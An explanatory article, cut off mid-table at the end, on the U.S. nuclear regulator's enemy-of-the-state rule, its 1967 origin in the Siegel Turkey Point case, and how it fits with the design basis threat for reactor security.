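# The Enemy-of-the-State Rule and the Limits of Operator Responsibility for Attacks by States

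## What does the enemy-of-the-state rule say?

The enemy-of-the-state rule is a U.S. regulation that excuses a company applying for a license to build and run a nuclear reactor from taking measures specifically meant to protect the plant against attack by an enemy of the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, published the rule in September 1967, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has kept it in force. Lawyers cite it as 10 CFR 50.13, section 50.13 of Title 10 (Energy) of the Code of Federal Regulations.

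Commercial nuclear plants in the United States keep their own armed guards, and the NRC requires those guards to be able to defeat attackers of a certain strength. The enemy-of-the-state rule limits this duty by exempting the company from preparing for certain attacks. How the two rules fit together is less clear than it seems, partly because of the wording.

### The wording

The rule is a single sentence, given in full in the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). It applies to an applicant, meaning a company that wants a license to construct and operate a "production or utilization facility" or wants to amend such a license. A utilization facility is in practice a reactor, and a production facility is a plant that makes or separates nuclear material such as plutonium. Read strictly, the rule does not cover a company that already holds a license and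 asks for no change to it. Summaries tend to omit this limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), for example, describes the rule as being about what nuclear plants in general must protect against.

The applicant need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against the attacks in question. Design features include thicker walls or a buried control room, and "other measures" is broad enough to include guards, fences and procedures. The words "specific purpose" limit this exemption. American plants surround the reactor with a containment structure of steel-reinforced concrete to hold in radioactivity after an accident. The structure would also reduce the damage from some attacks, but the applicant must still build it because it is needed for accidents. The applicant may leave out extra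 concrete that would be justified only as protection against an enemy's bomb, though the rule doesn't prevent a company from adding it voluntarily.

The attacker must be "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The section does not define "enemy", and the words "or other person" extend the rule well beyond governments. In law a "person" can be an individual or an organization, so on its face the phrase could include a terrorist group or a lone saboteur with a foreign cause. The rule is just as broad about the acts it covers, which are "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage" that the enemy directs against the facility. The mention of sabotage matters because a single disgruntled employee can commit it.

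The second part of the rule concerns America's own weapons. It excuses the applicant from protecting the plant against the "use or deployment of weapons incident to U.S. defense activities". If the armed forces station missiles near a reactor, for example, the company does not have to design the plant to withstand a misfire. The word "deployment" extends the excuse to weapons that the military has put in place but not used.

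### The same rule in the newer licensing frameworks

Section 50.13 belongs to Part 50 of Title 10, the oldest of three sets of rules under which a company can license a reactor. Under Part 50, a company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating license. Part 52 lets it apply for both at once. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates Part 50 to 1956 and Part 52 to 1989, and reports that regulators developed both around light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that makes up the existing fleet. The NRC published Part 53, an optional third route intended for newer designs, on March 30, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives its effective date as April 29, 2026.

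All three contain the rule. The NRC published the Part 52 version, section 52.10, in August 2007, and *Attacks and destructive acts* (NRC, 2007) reproduces it. Its two limbs match the 1967 text almost word for word, but it excuses a longer list of parties. The list includes applicants for an early site permit (approval of a site before a decision to build) and for a standard design certification (approval of a reactor design that many plants can then use). A reactor vendor that will never own a plant is therefore excused on the same terms as the utility that buys from it.

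Section 53.110, the Part 53 version, goes further by listing "Licensees" first, ahead of the various applicants, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* (2026). A licensee is a company that already holds a license, or in everyday terms, the plant's operator. So for reactors under Part 53, no one can argue that the excuse lapses once the company has its license. The NRC otherwise kept the Cold War wording, even though Orrick describes Part 53 as the first significant shift in the approach to reactor licensing since 1956.

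The original rule also remains in place. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, still listed section 50.13 in *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* on July 16, 2026, under the heading "Requirement of License, Exceptions". The NRC (2026) had proposed a sweeping revision of its reactor licensing rules on July 1, but a proposed rule does not change the existing rules until the agency makes it final.

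### What a license demands

To get a reactor license, a company must give the NRC its technical design and safety analysis, evidence about its finances, and plans for fires, emergencies, and physical security. The NRC then has to decide whether the plant would be safe enough. The legal term for this is "adequate protection". In comments on a proposed NRC rule, the California Attorney General and other states say that the fundamental mandate Congress gave the agency in the Atomic Energy Act is to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public health and safety".

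Congress did not define adequate protection numerically, so the NRC's commissioners decide what level is adequate, without regard to cost. A plant that falls below that level cannot argue that the fix is too expensive, but the NRC can weigh cost when it considers improvements beyond it. "Reasonable assurance" does not mean certainty. Security rules have traditionally used the stricter-sounding phrase "high assurance", but according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases are functionally the same and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

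The NRC's main security concern at a power plant is radiological sabotage. The Congressional Research Service explains that this term covers any deliberate act against a plant that could expose people to dangerous radiation, either directly or through a chain of later failures. The definition does not depend on who commits the act or why.

### The design basis threat

No plant can be secure against every imaginable attacker, so the NRC defines a design basis threat, or DBT, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. Engineers also use "design basis" for the worst earthquake or flood that a structure must be built to survive. The DBT has been in the regulations since 1979. The NRC keeps one version for radiological sabotage, which shapes security at ordinary power plants, and another for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon.

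The public text is section 73.1, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, and it covers plants under all three licensing frameworks. The attackers it describes are formidable:

- They have military training and skills, know which equipment to hit, and are "willing to kill or be killed".
- They may come as one group or several, through one entry point or many, by force, stealth or deception.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and can use vehicles on land and water.
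- They may have help from an insider, who might pass them information, disable alarms or join in the violence.

The section also includes an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and on water, and a cyber attack. Attackers may coordinate either kind of vehicle bomb with an assault. The text gives no further detail about the cyber attack.

The public text leaves out the numbers. Classified documents set out details such as the attackers' weapons and ammunition. An outsider can therefore learn what kind of attack a plant must withstand, but not how large. The NRC's stated principle is that the attack should be no larger than a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle. NRC staff keep both the public text and the classified details under review against intelligence reports and, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, send the commissioners a written assessment of the threat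 every year.

### From the threat to guards and fences

To turn this description into a working defense, the operator's security staff first identify the plant's "target sets", which are combinations of equipment whose loss together could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. For example, a cooling pump, its backup and the power supply to both might form a target set, but the pump alone would not, because the backup could take over. Attackers must destroy a complete set to succeed, so defenders need to protect only one element of each set.

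The site has three zones around those targets: an outer area that the owner controls, a protected area behind access barriers, and inside it a vital area that fewer employees may enter. The NRC lists four functions that the defense must perform: detect, assess, interdict and neutralize. A sensor registers movement at the fence, an officer checks a camera to see whether it is an intruder or an animal, and armed responders get between the intruders and the equipment and stop them. Fences, locked doors and concrete barriers mostly delay attackers so that responders have time to arrive. If a detected attacker needs eight minutes to reach a pump, the attack fails if responders arrive in four and win the fight.

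The operator writes all of this into a security plan, a contingency plan and a training plan for its officers, and the NRC reviews and approves each. Current rules require at least ten armed responders. By the industry's count in the 2014 congressional report, the country's 65 plant sites employed more than 5,000 security staff, about 75 per site across all shifts. The NRC can also authorize certain licensees to use machine guns, under a statutory provision described in its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

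Mock attacks test whether the plan works. Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to test each nuclear power plant at least once every three years with a "force-on-force" exercise, in which a mock attack team tries to reach a complete target set. In 2012 the NRC ran 23 of these inspections, 22 of them at power plants. It found deficiencies in 11, most of low significance, and in one exercise the mock attackers succeeded in "destroying" or damaging a complete target set. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which licensees will run the drills and the NRC will observe.

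More of the NRC's security rules may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to cut unnecessary burdens from its rules, and the security proposal of June 2026 is part of the response. It would drop the minimum of ten responders and let each operator work out how many it needs. It would also exempt a plant from most of the main security section if the operator could show that attackers within the DBT could not cause a release of radiation above set dose limits, even if no guards or operators acted to stop it. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years and maintains that protection would remain adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defenses. The proposal was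 still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. The proposal would keep the DBT as the standard for operating power reactors.

### Excused from sabotage, obliged to stop saboteurs

Sections 73.1 and 50.13 seem to conflict. Section 73.1 obliges an operator to defend against trained, suicidal attackers with automatic weapons and a collaborator inside the plant. Section 50.13 excuses an applicant from measures specifically against sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a government or some "other person". The attackers described in Section 73.1 might also be enemies of the United States under Section 50.13.

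The DBT classifies attackers by what they can do, but section 50.13 classifies them by who they are. Suppose a small team with rifles, explosives and a bribed employee comes over the fence. If a domestic extremist group sent the team, the operator must be able to defeat it. If a foreign intelligence service sent an identical team, section 50.13, read literally, excuses the operator from measures aimed specifically at that attack. The guards on duty could not tell who had sent the team and would respond the same way in either case.

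If "enemy" includes anyone who mounts an armed assault on an American reactor, the excuse also covers the domestic group, and the DBT has almost no one left to describe. But limiting the word to foreign armed forces means the phrase "or other person" adds very little, and it makes the mention of sabotage seem odd.

The NRC has never treated the excuse as unlimited. It designed its first DBT, in the late 1970s, to be consistent with the rule. In a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, it explained that the rule was mainly about "attacks that typically could only be carried out by foreign military organizations". This explanation describes attacks by the capability they require, while the sentence the AEC published in 1967 considers only who the attacker is.

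## Why was the rule adopted in 1967?

The AEC adopted the enemy-of-the-state rule while a Miami lawyer, Paul Siegel, was trying to make the agency consider whether Cuba might bomb two reactors planned for the coast south of the city. The agency said it had never asked applicants to prepare for enemy attack, and the rule codified this practice. Siegel took the AEC to court and lost in 1968.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the agency spent most of its attention and resources on promotion and on developing nuclear weapons. Utilities ordered few reactors between 1963 and 1966, but then both orders and local opposition surged. Turkey Point, the Florida plant that worried Siegel, was one of several that drew well-publicized objections between 1966 and 1968.

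### The Turkey Point case

Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, a swampy, unpopulated site on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of Miami. Judge McGowan's (1968) appeals court opinion in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America* recounts what happened next. The AEC's staff and a committee of independent experts examined the application, and the agency then called a hearing before a board of one federal hearing examiner and two technical experts. The board had to decide, among other things, whether the reactors would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety, two tests set by the Atomic Energy Act.

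Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part because he feared a "bombing attack" on the reactors from Cuba, where the Soviet Union had stationed nuclear missiles in 1962. In his brief, he cited Cuba's nearness, its Communist government and "the instability of its leader". He also argued that the board should not judge the danger by the state of the world in 1967, because the company expected to run the reactors from 1970 through 2011.

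The parties argued over Siegel's request at a conference on February 10, 1967. The board let him take part, but on February 14 it asked the AEC's commissioners whether it should consider enemy action. Six days later they replied that they had approved a proposed rule on the subject on February 9 and that the board should not take up the matter. At the hearing Siegel apparently offered no witnesses. He tried to raise the question in cross-examination, but the board stopped him. It then recommended the construction permits, stating that it had not considered enemy action.

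Siegel also objected to the proposed rule and asked for a formal hearing with evidence on the record. The AEC refused but offered him a conversation with its Director of Regulation, which he did not accept. On August 4 the commissioners rejected his objections to the permits. They adopted the rule on September 19, and it took effect on October 26. Nobody had testified in either proceeding about what Cuba could do to the reactors or what it would cost to protect them.

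It isn't certain that Siegel caused the rule. In a mid-1970s law review critique in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, Deinken credits Siegel's case with prompting it, while the AEC said the rule codified its existing practice. The dates fit either account, since the commissioners approved the proposal one day before the conference on Siegel's request.

### How the court read the Atomic Energy Act

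Siegel challenged both the permits and the rule before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Three judges ruled against him in *Siegel v. AEC* on August 6, 1968. The outcome depended on what Congress had meant by the two tests in the Act.

The court read "common defense and security" as referring to nuclear materials and secrets. It concluded that Congress wanted to stop the new industry from using up material the military needed, to keep privately held material from being lost or stolen, and to deny both material and classified information to disloyal people. It read "health and safety of the public" as referring to the danger that industrial accidents posed to workers and neighbors. On this reading, neither phrase covers an air raid on a reactor, although a raid would affect both the country's security and the neighbors' health.

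The words of the Act do not require so narrow a reading. The Act defines the "common defense and security" as that of the United States. McGowan found no specific sign that Congress wanted the AEC to consider enemy attack, but Deinken, who went through the congressional debates, found no explanation of the health and safety test at all. Congress seems not to have addressed the question. The court resolved the doubt in the agency's favor because the Act gave the AEC a "virtually unique" breadth of responsibility. It held only that the AEC was allowed to leave enemy attack out of licensing. On the same reasoning, the agency could probably have required some protection.

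Siegel also relied on the Price-Anderson amendments of 1957, which set up insurance and government indemnity for reactor accidents. The amendments excluded claims arising from acts of war, but a congressional committee had expected them to cover sabotage that wasn't an act of war. Siegel took this as evidence that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The court called it "very slender support". A law about who pays for an incident doesn't determine what an applicant must prove before building a reactor.

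According to the opinion, an applicant must prove that the plant is secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but Congress did not expect him to show that it would be "invulnerable" to whatever a foreign enemy might send against it in 1984. An operator should answer for a careless engineer and cannot be expected to defeat an air force, but many attackers fall between these two cases. In November 1972, three hijackers forced an airliner to circle the government's nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into them. The hijacking was not the operator's failing, and as far as anyone knew, the hijackers were not agents of a foreign power.

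The AEC had paid little attention to people like these. It published an appraisal of sabotage in 1968 that judged an act large enough to endanger the public "virtually incredible", but the appraisal considered only a lone saboteur, as Deinken points out. Then in 1974 an AEC appeal board read the rule as excusing applicants from designing against any malicious attack, whatever the attacker's allegiance. The court had approved an excuse for foreign enemies, and within six years the agency was applying it to everyone. (A different federal court, the Ninth Circuit, has since remarked that the breadth of *Siegel* would not apply today.)

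### Impracticable defenses

The AEC gave several reasons for the rule in its August order on the permits and in the notice that accompanied the rule in September. The most prominent was that protecting a reactor against "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons" was "simply not practicable". In the August order, the AEC also said that a civilian company could not accurately predict what form an attack would take.

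If the Soviet Union had attacked Miami with nuclear weapons, extra concrete at Turkey Point would probably have saved few people. Chester and Chester (1970) studied the plant as a civil defense problem. They set off high explosives against scale models of the reactor's pressure vessel and shielding to find out how close a nuclear weapon would have to land to break the vessel open and release the radioactive contents. They concluded that a reactor in a target area would add few casualties to those caused by the weapon unless the weapon hit it almost directly. An enemy who wanted a direct hit would have to aim many missiles at the plant, which made it a prohibitively expensive target.

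Siegel was worried about a smaller threat, a bombing raid from Cuba, and a defense that cannot stop every weapon may still be useful against some. In the early 1950s, some experts had already urged companies to build reactors underground, where the earth would partly protect them. Diamond (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative*, quotes the AEC's first general manager, Carroll Wilson, as recalling "absolutely zero interest" in the idea. Diamond attributes this to a fear in government and industry that moving underground would imply that existing reactors were unsafe. Cost may also have mattered, but on this account officials rejected the idea for the sake of appearances, before anyone had shown it to be impractical.

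Smaller measures were also available. A 1973 industry security standard, which Deinken cites, advised designers to minimize openings into buildings, avoid landscaping that would hide an intruder, and check where vital pipes and cables ran. These measures would not stop a bomber, but they would help against a raiding party, and they are much easier to include in a design than to add to a finished plant. Yet the AEC asked for a security plan only when a company applied for its operating license, with construction nearly complete. By then a delay could cost between $1 million and $5 million a month, and the agency rarely refused to license a plant it had allowed a company to build.

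When critics pressed for more protection, the AEC replied that preventing attacks would require "armed camps". Deinken objected that this treated every attack as a full-scale invasion and ignored sabotage, theft and extortion, which were more likely. But Deinken's "malevolent acts" expressly exclude a massive attack by another country's armed forces, so even the rule's most thorough critic of the 1970s did not dispute its core, which excuses operators from defending against such an attack.

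A better argument for the AEC than the one about hydrogen bombs is that the rule limited what an applicant had to prove. McGowan warned that without it an applicant would have to show that its plant was protected against foreign enemies "now and throughout its entire life". He wrote that this burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. He attributed this judgment to the AEC and cited no estimate of cost, but the worry is reasonable, because if any citizen could propose a new enemy weapon at each hearing, no company could know when it had done enough.

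A regulator can solve this problem by specifying the largest attack a plant must withstand, rather than excluding enemy attacks entirely. The NRC later did this with the design basis threat. The AEC was already setting similar limits for accidents. In 1971 it sorted possible accidents into nine classes for its environmental reviews and told applicants to evaluate all but the first and the last. It considered accidents in the first class too minor to affect the environment, and those in the last, which were more severe than the plant was designed for, too improbable to need discussion. The impracticability of a complete defense justifies limiting what the applicant must do, but it does not justify requiring no defense at all.

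### The military's job

The AEC also argued that defending the country against "hostile enemy acts" was the responsibility of the armed forces and the internal security agencies. It called this a settled tradition, under which all citizens share the burdens of defense. The argument is strong when applied to combat, since a power company has no radar network or fighter aircraft, and few people would want it to acquire them. If each company had to buy its own air defense, its customers would also be paying for protection that the government provides to everyone else out of taxes.

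This argument is weaker when applied to the building. The Air Force can intercept a bomber on its way to Turkey Point, but only the applicant can put the reactor underground or choose a different site, and these measures matter most when interception fails. The AEC itself relied on the building to some extent, observing in its September notice that the massive containment and rapid-shutdown systems "could serve a useful purpose" in an enemy attack, although engineers had designed them for accidents. Having cited this benefit, the agency had no obvious reason to refuse even to consider whether a little added protection against attack would be worth the cost.

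The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 soon gave critics a new way to attack this reason. It requires federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the same appeals court that had decided *Siegel* ruled that the AEC could not treat an environmental effect as dealt with merely because another agency was responsible for it. Deinken argued that the AEC could therefore no longer rely on the claim that enemy attacks were the military's responsibility, at least in environmental statements.

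Deinken proposed that agencies weigh an event's probability against the harm it would do, so that a very harmful event would deserve discussion even if it was unlikely. Sabotage of a reactor would qualify. A draft AEC study of 1974 estimated that a large release of radiation might kill 2,300 people, injure 4,600 and cause up to $6 billion in property damage. But the environmental law mainly requires an agency to consider and disclose effects. A company could have fully described the consequences of an attack and still built the same plant, unless the AEC found that the danger outweighed the benefits.

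### Secret information

The AEC also said that much of the relevant information was classified and that it was undesirable to discuss the rest in public. This was a real difficulty for the kind of hearing Siegel wanted. To examine whether a reactor could survive a given bomb, the board would have had to discuss the reactor's weakest points at a public hearing.

It was nevertheless odd for the AEC to plead ignorance of weapons, since it developed and tested the country's nuclear bombs. It could have studied the problem in secret and published only the resulting requirement, much as the NRC now does with the design basis threat. Secrecy is a good reason to limit Siegel's cross-examination, but it doesn't explain why the company should be free of any duty. Deinken added that secrecy would not excuse the AEC under the new environmental law either, because under the Calvert Cliffs decision the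 only excuse was a clear conflict with another statute.

The AEC's record is another reason for caution. In 1964 one of its laboratories, Brookhaven, estimated that a major reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. Federal officials withheld the figures for more than seven years, according to Diamond, and the AEC cited uncertainties in the study as its reason. The AEC was also working hard to win public acceptance for nuclear power. Walker describes how it adopted less alarming terms, changing "maximum credible accident" to "design basis accident". There is no direct evidence that the AEC adopted the enemy-of-the-state rule to avoid bad publicity. But it would not have welcomed a public hearing on the bombing of a reactor near Miami, even if none of the information had been classified.

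### A risk shared by the whole nation

The AEC's last reason was that reactors were not special. In its September notice, it explained that other structures play "vital roles within our complex industrial economy" and that an enemy might attack those too. The nation as a whole shared the risk. The government did not make refineries or steel mills prove that they could survive an air raid, so by this reasoning it should not require that of power plants.

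One objection to the AEC's argument from equal treatment is that a bombed steel mill does not contaminate the surrounding country. The AEC licensed reactors under a special law because of what they contain, and it required far more protection against accidents at reactors than anyone required at steel mills. Yet it wanted to treat reactors as ordinary industrial buildings when it came to enemy attack. That may be right for an attack so large that the reactor hardly matters, as in the cases Chester and Chester considered. It is less convincing for a limited raid in which the release of radiation would be the main harm.

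The other answer is that the company had chosen the site. The whole country shared the risk of war with Cuba, but a release of radiation would do the most harm to people living near Turkey Point, such as those 25 miles away. The AEC did examine sites for other dangers that a company had not created, such as earthquake faults, and it considered how many people lived nearby. In the early 1960s, opponents defeated a proposed reactor at Ravenswood, in New York City, mainly over population density, and another at Bodega Bay, in California, over the risk of an earthquake. Nobody argued that a reactor's location was irrelevant because the whole nation shared the risk of earthquakes.

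The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect because an enemy can choose its target. An enemy with long-range missiles can reach a reactor anywhere in the country, so moving the plant a few hundred miles north would achieve nothing against the Soviet Union. Distance helps only against a weaker enemy with short-range weapons, such as Cuba, which was the specific subject of Siegel's complaint. A shared risk can explain why a company need not pay for national defense, but it can't explain why the regulator should ignore a danger that is greater at one site than at another when the company can still choose between them. The AEC continued to ignore that danger. In May 1974, in a case about the Philadelphia Electric Company, one of its licensing boards read the rule as barring any consideration of enemy attack in judging whether a particular facility was suitable.

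### Judging the threat decades ahead

Siegel's point about the years 1970 through 2011 is probably the most troublesome for the AEC. A company sets the thickness of the walls and the position of the reactor at the start and keeps them for decades. The threat that matters for those choices is the worst one likely to arise during the plant's life, and the world situation in 1967 was a poor guide to it.

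The court drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because nobody could know what weapons an enemy would have in 1984, it thought it unreasonable to make an applicant prove that its plant would withstand them. That uncertainty does make it hard to write a precise requirement, but it is also a reason to build in some margin, as engineers do for floods and earthquakes that nobody can predict exactly.

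Chester and Chester had based their reassuring conclusion about targeting on "existing missile accuracies", an assumption that soon went out of date. In January 1980 a Seattle resident, William Watson, petitioned for a new rule, arguing that nuclear-armed cruise missiles could now hit a particular building or storage pond. The NRC (1980) published his petition for comment. It would have required any plant storing more than 100,000 curies (a measure of radioactivity) of long-lived nuclear products to keep them from reaching the atmosphere, even if a weapon of almost five megatons exploded on the ground at the site. Watson was right to revisit the assumption about accuracy, but his proposal demanded something close to the total protection that the AEC had called impracticable in 1967, and the NRC never replaced the old wording with it.

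Non-nuclear attack, which was closer to Siegel's original fear, also became easier to imagine. Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq in June 1981. Six years later a Cuban air force general, Rafael del Pino, defected to the United States and told the New York Times that Cuban pilots practiced a raid on Homestead Air Force Base, which like Turkey Point is south of Miami. Treaster (1987) reported in *Defecting General Says Cuba Has Plan to Raid Base in U.S* that two squadrons of MiG-23 jets drilled for the mission every three months on a 23-minute course, which matched the flying time to Homestead.

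Del Pino's account only partly supports Siegel. The newspaper could not verify it, the plan was for retaliation if the United States attacked first, and the target was a military base. The article doesn't mention the reactors. But it suggests that a Cuban air raid on that stretch of coast, which the AEC had declined to discuss twenty years earlier, was more than a private citizen's fantasy. American officials told Treaster that they had known Cuba could strike Florida, but not that it had so specific a plan. This slightly weakens the argument that a company could leave such threats to the defense agencies because they were better informed.

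Cuba never attacked Turkey Point, but that doesn't show that the AEC was right to exclude the question, since a danger can be worth preparing for even if it never happens. Nor does it show that thicker walls would have been worth their cost, which nobody estimated at the time. A regulator that cannot foresee threats decades ahead can still review them every few years and adjust what can still be changed, such as guards, barriers and procedures. The 1967 rule has no provision for such reviews, so it excuses the applicant from measures against an enemy's weapons on the same terms however much those weapons improve.

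## Who counts as an enemy, and does the rule cover state hackers?

The NRC has never defined "enemy" for the purposes of section 50.13. Since the late 1970s it has mostly avoided the question by describing the attacks an operator must stop in terms of the attackers' training, weapons and equipment. In 1994, and when the NRC revised the DBT again in the mid-2000s, the nuclear industry argued that operators should not have to defend against the country's enemies. Both times the NRC replied, in effect, that whether operators are excused depends on what an attack requires, not on who orders it. That test works well for truck bombs but is harder to apply to hackers, because a foreign government can break into a company's computers with methods that criminals also use.

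### The first security rules

When the NRC took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, it inherited the enemy-of-the-state rule and an appeal board's view that the rule excused applicants from designing against any malicious attack. *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that protection varied from plant to plant and that some guard forces had major shortcomings. It attributed the differences largely to the NRC's past failure to define a minimum threat that operators had to prepare for.

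By then the NRC had begun to fill the gap. It published requirements for the physical protection of power reactors on February 24, 1977, according to *Memorandum in Support of Proposed Rule Making*, a lawyers' petition about physical searches at reactors (Charnoff and Silberg, 1977). In its catalog entry for an old letter about these requirements, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) describes them as establishing on-site security against "industrial sabotage". That phrase doesn't specify who commits the sabotage, so an operator preparing for it had to consider the intruders' weapons and routes but had no reason to consider their nationality.

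The DBT, which entered the regulations in 1979, worked the same way. No terrorist had ever attacked an American power reactor, so the NRC based its hypothetical attackers on past terrorist attacks on other targets. The DBT described a small group of trained people who might have help from an insider, and from the start it assumed they would be willing to die. The description did not exclude people working for a foreign power.

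### Truck bombs

The dispute over section 50.13 came when the NRC tried to add a vehicle to the attackers' equipment. In the mid-1970s it had proposed barriers to keep vehicles away from a plant's vital areas, but the commissioners left them out of the final requirements. They reconsidered after the Beirut bombing of 1983, and decided in 1988 that contingency plans would be enough. In June 1991 they turned down a petition for permanent protection, partly because they knew of only one truck bomb attack in the United States, at a mathematics laboratory in Wisconsin in 1970.

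Two events in February 1993 changed their minds. A trespasser drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and less than three weeks later terrorists exploded a rented van under the World Trade Center in New York. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rule, *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), expanded the DBT to include vehicle bombs and land vehicles that carry attackers and their equipment. Operators had to install barriers against both.

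The industry based part of its opposition on section 50.13. In comments filed with the NRC in January 1994, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), whose members included every company building or running a commercial nuclear plant in the country, wrote that an enemy of the United States appeared to have bombed the World Trade Center. It added that the attackers in the existing DBT already amounted to a paramilitary force. It also quoted the NRC's own chairman, Ivan Selin, who had told reporters that paramilitary attacks were beyond "what it makes sense for licensees to do". (NUMARC described section 50.13 as excusing "a licensee", although the rule names only an applicant.)

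NUMARC accepted that vehicle barriers were a prudent way to protect employees and equipment, and considered spending $500,000 to $1 million per site more than adequate. It was more worried about what the NRC might require next, because the agency was also reviewing the size and equipment of the attacking force. NUMARC therefore asked for a "clear demarcation of the capability" at which responsibility would pass to the federal government under section 50.13.

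This request is hard to reconcile with the point about the World Trade Center. If the excuse applies once attackers reach a certain level of capability, it doesn't matter whether the bombers were enemies. But if it covers all enemies, however weak, it can't depend on a capability threshold.

The NRC replied first that vehicle barriers were practical. It recalled that section 50.13 had come out of a dispute over whether a reactor should withstand a missile attack from Cuba, and it saw a "significant difference in the practicality" of stopping a missile and building a vehicle barrier at a safe distance. Using a missile as the comparison helped the NRC's case, since Siegel had asked about a bombing attack more generally. But the difference is real, because an operator could build a suitable barrier from commercially available materials but could not buy a missile defense at all.

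The NRC also pointed out that people could build a truck bomb without a foreign government's help, because the vehicle, explosives and know-how were all available inside the United States. The World Trade Center conspirators had ties to Middle Eastern extremists, but the NRC thought it more significant that they had organized the attack in the United States and bought their materials on the open market. It concluded that a truck bomb at a nuclear plant would not "almost certainly" be the work of an enemy. It reasoned similarly about the word "paramilitary", noting that some armed, trained groups are entirely domestic and that the DBT had described such a group before it included a truck.

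On this reasoning, the excuse covers a type of attack only if hardly anyone except an enemy could carry it out. A regulator can apply that test in advance, without knowing who will attack. The Oklahoma City bombing supported the NRC's view of the facts. In April 1995, less than eight months after the rule took effect, an American, Timothy McVeigh, destroyed a federal building there with a truck bomb. But section 50.13 covers "sabotage" and allows the enemy to be a single person, and the NRC did not explain what kind of sabotage only an enemy could commit.

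### Was al-Qaeda an enemy of the United States?

After al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC tightened the DBT by order in April 2003. Congress then told it to revise the regulation and consider twelve factors, including attacks by several teams, suicide attacks and cyber threats. The resulting rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), expanded the DBT to include attackers who could come in several groups through several entrances, travel by water, and have more than one accomplice inside the plant. Commenters in 1994 had listed all of these as gaps, so NUMARC had been right to expect the DBT to grow.

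The new rule also had a stronger legal basis than the one on vehicles. In 1994 the NRC justified the barriers as a substantial improvement worth its cost, and denied that the World Trade Center bombing required it to redefine adequate protection. In 2007 it did redefine adequate protection, so the NRC could no longer consider cost when deciding which attackers an operator had to defend against.

Several commenters complained that the NRC had not clearly distinguished an "enemy of the state" from the attackers in the DBT, and that nobody could tell where the operator's responsibility ended. Others argued that the NRC's remarks about enemies in the vehicle rule seemed to fit an organization like al-Qaeda, and that the NRC should explain why it did not treat al-Qaeda as an enemy of the state.

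Al-Qaeda was an enemy of the United States in the ordinary sense of the word. If section 50.13 covers everything an enemy does, it excused operators from measures aimed at the group whose attacks led the NRC to strengthen the DBT.

The industry instead took the DBT to be the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop, and held the national defense establishment responsible for anything larger. On this view, any increase in the DBT would conflict with section 50.13.

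The NRC rejected both arguments. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service later quoted, it explained that the 1967 rule was "primarily intended" to relieve private operators of responsibility for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The DBT, by contrast, does not focus on the "identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of the attackers. An attack that exceeds it is "beyond-DBT" whether or not an enemy carries it out. The NRC added that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are "not equivalent concepts", and that it could therefore raise the DBT without necessarily affecting section 50.13.

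The industry's argument fails because it confuses the limit set by the design basis threat (DBT) with the limit set by the enemy-of-the-state rule. The size of the DBT depends partly on what private guards can do, and the NRC observed that it might raise the DBT if better means of response became available to them. But giving guards better rifles would not change which attacks only a foreign military can carry out. A group of private attackers with one more member than the DBT allows for is still not a foreign army.

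The NRC's answer was still incomplete. It did not say whether al-Qaeda was an enemy, because under its approach the operator's duty did not depend on that. Elsewhere in the same notice, it wrote that it had decided not to require operators to defend against "Enemies of the State" as defined by section 50.13. That section contains neither the phrase nor a definition, and the remark suggests that the attacker's identity does limit the operator's duty. The NRC also denied only that an increase in the DBT "automatically" conflicts with section 50.13, which leaves open that some increase might.

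### Identity and capability compared

The table below separates the attacker's identity from the capability that the attack requires, with an example for each combination.

| Attacker | Attack within the DBT | Attack beyond the DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Private group | Domestic extremists send a few trained gunmen with explosives and a bribed employee. The operator must be able to stop them. | Terrorists hijack an airliner and fly it into the plant. The operator need not stop the plane but must have plans to limit the damage. |
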